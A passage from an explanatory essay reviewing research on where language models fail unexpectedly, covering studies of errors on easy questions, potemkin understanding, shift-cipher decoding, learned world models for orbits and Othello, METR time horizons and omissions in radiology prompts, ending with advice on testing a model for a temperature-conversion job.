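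The evidence that this happened with GPT-4 is thin. The best and worst scores at the 99 percent threshold differ by only 0.013. The scores also come from random pairs of questions, most of which don't change anyone's mind, so they depend heavily on what people expected before they saw an answer. Real users see many answers and may learn from them. The individual failures are more persuasive. Llama-2 70B kept track of who was playing where in a puzzle about a soccer team, which made people more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got the second puzzle wrong.

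### Errors on easy questions

If models reliably handled whatever people find easy, users could avoid errors by asking only easy questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such a safe range of questions in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They tested the models on sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a list.

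Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which used people's expectations to estimate the percentage of people who would fail it. The score depended on the number of carries for a sum and the number of letters for an anagram. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 had a score of 35, and unscrambling "acknowledgements" had a score of 97.

Difficulty for people was a useful guide to model performance, as models got fewer answers right on questions that were harder for people. But hardly any questions were easy enough for the models to answer reliably. No LLaMA model got 60 percent right even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. It made almost no mistakes on science questions up to medium difficulty, but still failed some very simple questions in other subjects.

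Models trained further to follow instructions gave more right answers than the raw models, but also more wrong ones, because they rarely declined to answer or produced something that wasn't an answer. People who checked the output often accepted wrong answers as right. Only easy sums and a wider range of anagrams were nearly safe, partly because anagrams are easy to check.

These percentages describe models released between 2020 and 2023, and the study left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar mistakes by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other newer models. These examples are anecdotal, as the researchers say, so they show that such mistakes still happened in 2024 but not how often. Those models are now old too.

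### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Teachers expect a student who can define a haiku to recognize one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this expectation is usually right. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out.

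Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a *keystone*. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible example into right and wrong uses, and let *F* be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions *S* can serve as a keystone if

every *f* in *F* that agrees with *f*\* on *S* also agrees with *f*\* everywhere else

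This depends on *F*, so an exam that works for people may not work for a model. A model with an interpretation that no person has could answer every question in *S* correctly and still misapply the concept. The paper calls this *potemkin understanding*, after villages that were supposedly only façades.

In a test of how often models can define a concept but fail to use it, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of their definitions were right. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40 percent of the time at producing an example and just as often at editing one. They misjudged whether something was an example about 28 percent of the time (the reported rate is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing). GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme,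 and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

A model might consistently apply a wrong version of a concept, as the student with the five-eight-five haikus does. To check for this, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its earlier answers about 32 percent of the time, so a consistent misunderstanding can't explain all of its errors. For the reasoning model o3-mini, the rate was less than 2 percent.

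Because a definition alone may be a poor test, even for a student, the researchers also required models to judge several examples correctly. Later performance was only modestly better. Their standard was strict, though. They counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions about it correctly, and a model that is right 90 percent of the time has only about a 35 percent chance of getting all ten right.

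It's also possible that people would fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. Those examples are weaker evidence than results from people taking the whole test would be, especially for the psychology questions, where models had to decide whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias. I suspect plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would get some of those wrong. The study still gives a good reason not to accept a definition as proof that a model can use a concept, but it doesn't measure how much worse models are than people.

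### Predicting errors from the training objective

These studies show that people's usual way of predicting one another is unreliable for language models, but they give less guidance on which answers to distrust. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by starting from what training rewards. A language model learns to give high probability to likely text, so the paper predicted more errors when the right answer was an improbable string of words, even in a task where probability shouldn't matter.

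Decoding a shift cipher is one such task. You encode a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and decode it by moving the letters back. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" There is only one correct decoding, and a person who can decode one sentence letter by letter can decode any other, however strange.

Bayes's rule shows why a model might find the strange ones harder:

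P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

IBM's speech recognizer used the same formula to choose between sentences that sounded alike. A perfect decoder gives the cipher text zero probability under every wrong message, so the last factor can't affect the result. A neural network seldom gives anything a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it gives the cipher text a probability of 0.9 under the right message and 0.1 under a similar but wrong one. (These numbers are invented.) The outcome then depends on which message is more likely as English:

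| The right message, as English | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| 20 times as likely as the wrong one | 0.99 |
| Equally likely | 0.90 |
| One twentieth as likely | 0.31 |

McCoy and colleagues make this argument at Marr's computational level, so it applies to any imperfect system that solves the problem well on average, whether or not it multiplies these probabilities.

They tested it with sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made the sentences less probable by replacing some words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and then less probable still by shuffling the words. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the original sentences and 13 percent of the shuffled ones. Its errors often looked like guesses at more ordinary text. When the right answer contained the unusual name "Annathon", GPT-4 wrote "Annabeth".

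The same reasoning predicts trouble with rare tasks. People on online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 2. GPT-4 did much better with 13, although a shift of 2 is no more complicated. It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

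People make some mistakes like these, as when a proofreader reads a misprint as the correct word, so the pattern doesn't show that GPT-4's process is unlike a person's. This doesn't matter much for prediction, because the forecast didn't depend on any assumption about the process.

### Whether the pattern survives in newer models

The probability of a sentence still affected accuracy in o1-preview, even though OpenAI trained the model to work through a problem in hidden steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview did much better than GPT-4 but decoded only 47 percent of the least probable sentences, compared with 92 percent of the most probable. This gap of 45 percentage points was slightly larger than GPT-4's.

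At first, o1 seemed to do as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent. But it used far more tokens on the second letters, so the rare version apparently still took more work. Equal scores on an easy test can also hide a difference that a harder test reveals. The model sorted most lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when every word began with "i", which makes sorting harder, it did clearly better in alphabetical order.

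Researchers have since tried to measure a model's biases separately from the evidence in the text. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) tests small versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 by giving them random strings of letters as if they were messages in a shift cipher. The strings encode nothing, so all 26 shifts are equally plausible. If a model kept choosing a shift of 13, that bias would have to come from the model.

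The training objective could also explain two of the best-known failures of language models. One is miscounting letters. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string but also answered 30 for a string of 29, and McCoy and colleagues point out that 30 is more common in text than 29. The other is the "reversal curse", which Berglund and others named in 2023 after finding that models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but doesn't reward the model for producing A after B.

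Those findings are now three years old, and a model from late 2026 may not fail in the same places. A model that writes out its steps can count letters one at a time, and a model that searches for a fact can read it in either direction. Finding out where a current model fails requires testing it, preferably by comparing its results on similar tasks, such as counting strings of 29 letters and of 30, or answering questions about obscure facts in the usual order and then in reverse. If it gets everything right, the test may just be too easy, as the acronyms were for o1.

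### What a model of planetary orbits learned

The training objective suggests which outputs will be hard, but it doesn't reveal which regularities a model has learned. In astronomy, two very different accounts could both predict where a planet would be. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which gave very accurate positions. Isaac Newton explained them by a force between the sun and a planet,

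*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's account also answers questions that Kepler's can't, such as how strong the force is.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of 10 million solar systems. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, using 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system as examples. If the model had been using Newton's law or something like it, a few examples should have been enough, but it predicted the forces poorly.

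They also trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied it to five samples of simulated galaxies. They then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each sample, and three of the five didn't include distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

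These results don't establish that the transformer had learned five laws of gravity. A program that has to fit a formula to poor predictions will return some formula, and it may well be a different one each time. Also, a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, although the force does, so the orbits gave the model little information about the mass it needed to predict the force. This could explain some errors in the size of the force, but not why so many of the formulas ignored distance.

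The result does show that the model's nearly perfect predictions of orbits did not indicate how well it would do on a closely related question. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the failure as still unclear and tries to find it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues mention earlier work in which a different kind of network did recover Newton's law, after researchers built his laws of motion into its design.

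The team's experiments with the board game Othello better illustrate how to identify what a model has learned instead. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move from a record of the game so far, and about 90 percent of the networks' top predictions were legal. A network could achieve this by tracking every piece on the board, or by tracking only enough to know which moves were legal.

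To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers used the fact that two different boards can allow exactly the same moves. They trained each network further on small sets of boards with random labels, then looked at how it labeled other boards. A network that represented the whole board would have no reason to treat two boards alike just because they allowed the same moves, but all five kinds of network tended to give such boards the same label. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

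This suggests that such a network will do well at continuing a game but worse at questions that depend on the whole board, such as which player has more pieces. When the team trained networks on questions of this kind, those that relied more on the true board did better.

### Using the time a task takes people

Forecasts can also use information about people without assuming that a model works as they do. Zhou and colleagues' difficulty scores are one example. Another comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which fits a curve relating a model's success on tasks to how long they take a skilled person. The model's *50 percent horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success, and its *80 percent horizon* is the shorter length at which the curve predicts an 80 percent chance.

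Some invented numbers show what these horizons imply about reliability. Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 64 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. If the odds of success follow the usual S-shaped curve (a logistic curve in the logarithm of time), they are 64/*t* for a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
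| 4 hours | 21% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 39 seconds | 99% |

On this curve, an assistant with a one-hour horizon would fail half of the tasks that take an hour. A user who needed 99 percent reliability could give it only tasks that take less than a minute.

Even that could be optimistic, because it assumes that the curve keeps rising towards 100 percent as tasks get shorter. Many of Zhou and colleagues' models made errors on the easiest questions, so for some kinds of task the curve may level off below 100 percent. A horizon is also an average over a set of tasks. An 80 percent chance might mean that the model fails each task one time in five, or that it always fails the same fifth of the tasks. Trying again would help only in the first case, and distinguishing the two requires results for individual tasks.

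### A failure that looks human

Some failures that look human may have a different cause. In one experiment, researchers added a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla to a chest scan, and 83 percent of radiologists searching the scan for nodules failed to report the gorilla. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Shin (2026) reports in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* that language models do something similar.

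Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios that each described a lung nodule along with an unrelated danger, such as a collapsed lung that was putting pressure on the heart. Four models received each scenario with three different instructions. When the instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, they mentioned the danger almost every time. When it was to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, they often left it out:

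| Model | Mentioned the danger in a nodule work-up |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

None of the models mentioned the danger when told to report only the nodule, which isn't surprising because they were following the instruction. The nodule work-up results are more worrying because that instruction didn't forbid mentioning other findings, and a doctor who noticed a collapsed lung would surely mention it.

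Models made similar omissions with images. Shin added a star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when counting ribs, but nearly always did when describing the image.

Shin thinks the models miss things because the prompt narrows what they report, not for the same reason as people. Human attention has a limited capacity, and transformers don't have the same bottleneck. The experiments fit this explanation but don't establish it, because they measured only what the models wrote. Researchers could check whether a model represents the collapsed lung internally while writing about the nodule, and whether strengthening that representation makes the model mention it.

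The practical advice depends less on the cause. In a test with 24 scenarios, a second model asked to look for anything important recovered every omitted finding. This result doesn't favor either explanation, because a second reader with a different question can also help human radiologists. But it does suggest that a hospital should test a model with the exact instructions it plans to use, since a model that finds every danger in an open-ended test may still omit most of them when someone asks about a nodule.

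### Testing a model for a particular job

Suppose a laboratory wants a language model to convert the temperatures in its records from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and finds that the model correctly converts 328°C to 622.4°F. Before testing further, the lab should write down the different ways the model might have done this, because afterwards it could make almost any result fit a favorite explanation. The model might have a general method for multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, or it might have learned many common conversions and be estimating the rest from those.

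The next step is to find temperatures for which the two methods would probably give different results. Both would convert 20 or 100 degrees correctly, so those temperatures don't help. A temperature such as 327.46 rarely appears in text, so a model with a general method should still answer 621.428, while one that relied on common conversions would probably be slightly off. The lab could also replace the 9/5 and 32 in the formula with 7/5 and 31, as McCoy and colleagues did. If the model fails only with the new formula, it may still convert temperatures well, but nobody should assume that it can handle other formulas.

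When the rival methods are hard to guess, the lab can use the other forecasts to choose what to test. It could try questions whose answers are improbable as text, rare versions of the task, questions that take people longer, and instructions that draw attention to something else. It should also include some questions that seem too easy to be worth testing.

The lab then needs enough tests to support the reliability it wants. If a model fails a proportion *p* of the time, the chance that it passes *n* random tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives approximately

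*p* = 3 / *n*

If the model converts 300 randomly chosen temperatures without a mistake, the lab can be fairly confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. To be equally confident that it fails less than 0.1 percent of the time, the lab would need about 3,000 correct conversions in a row.

This calculation applies only to temperatures drawn from the same source as the tests, so the lab should draw its test temperatures from its own records. If those records run from −80 to 400 degrees, the result is little evidence of how the model will perform at 2,000 degrees. The lab needs to run new tests if it uses a new version of the model or words the instruction differently. The calculation also doesn't cover inputs that someone chooses to make the model fail, as KataGo's opponents did.

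If the lab finds that the model makes mistakes with unusual decimals, it will at least know which conversions to check. But for this job, it would do better to have the model pass the numbers to an ordinary calculator.
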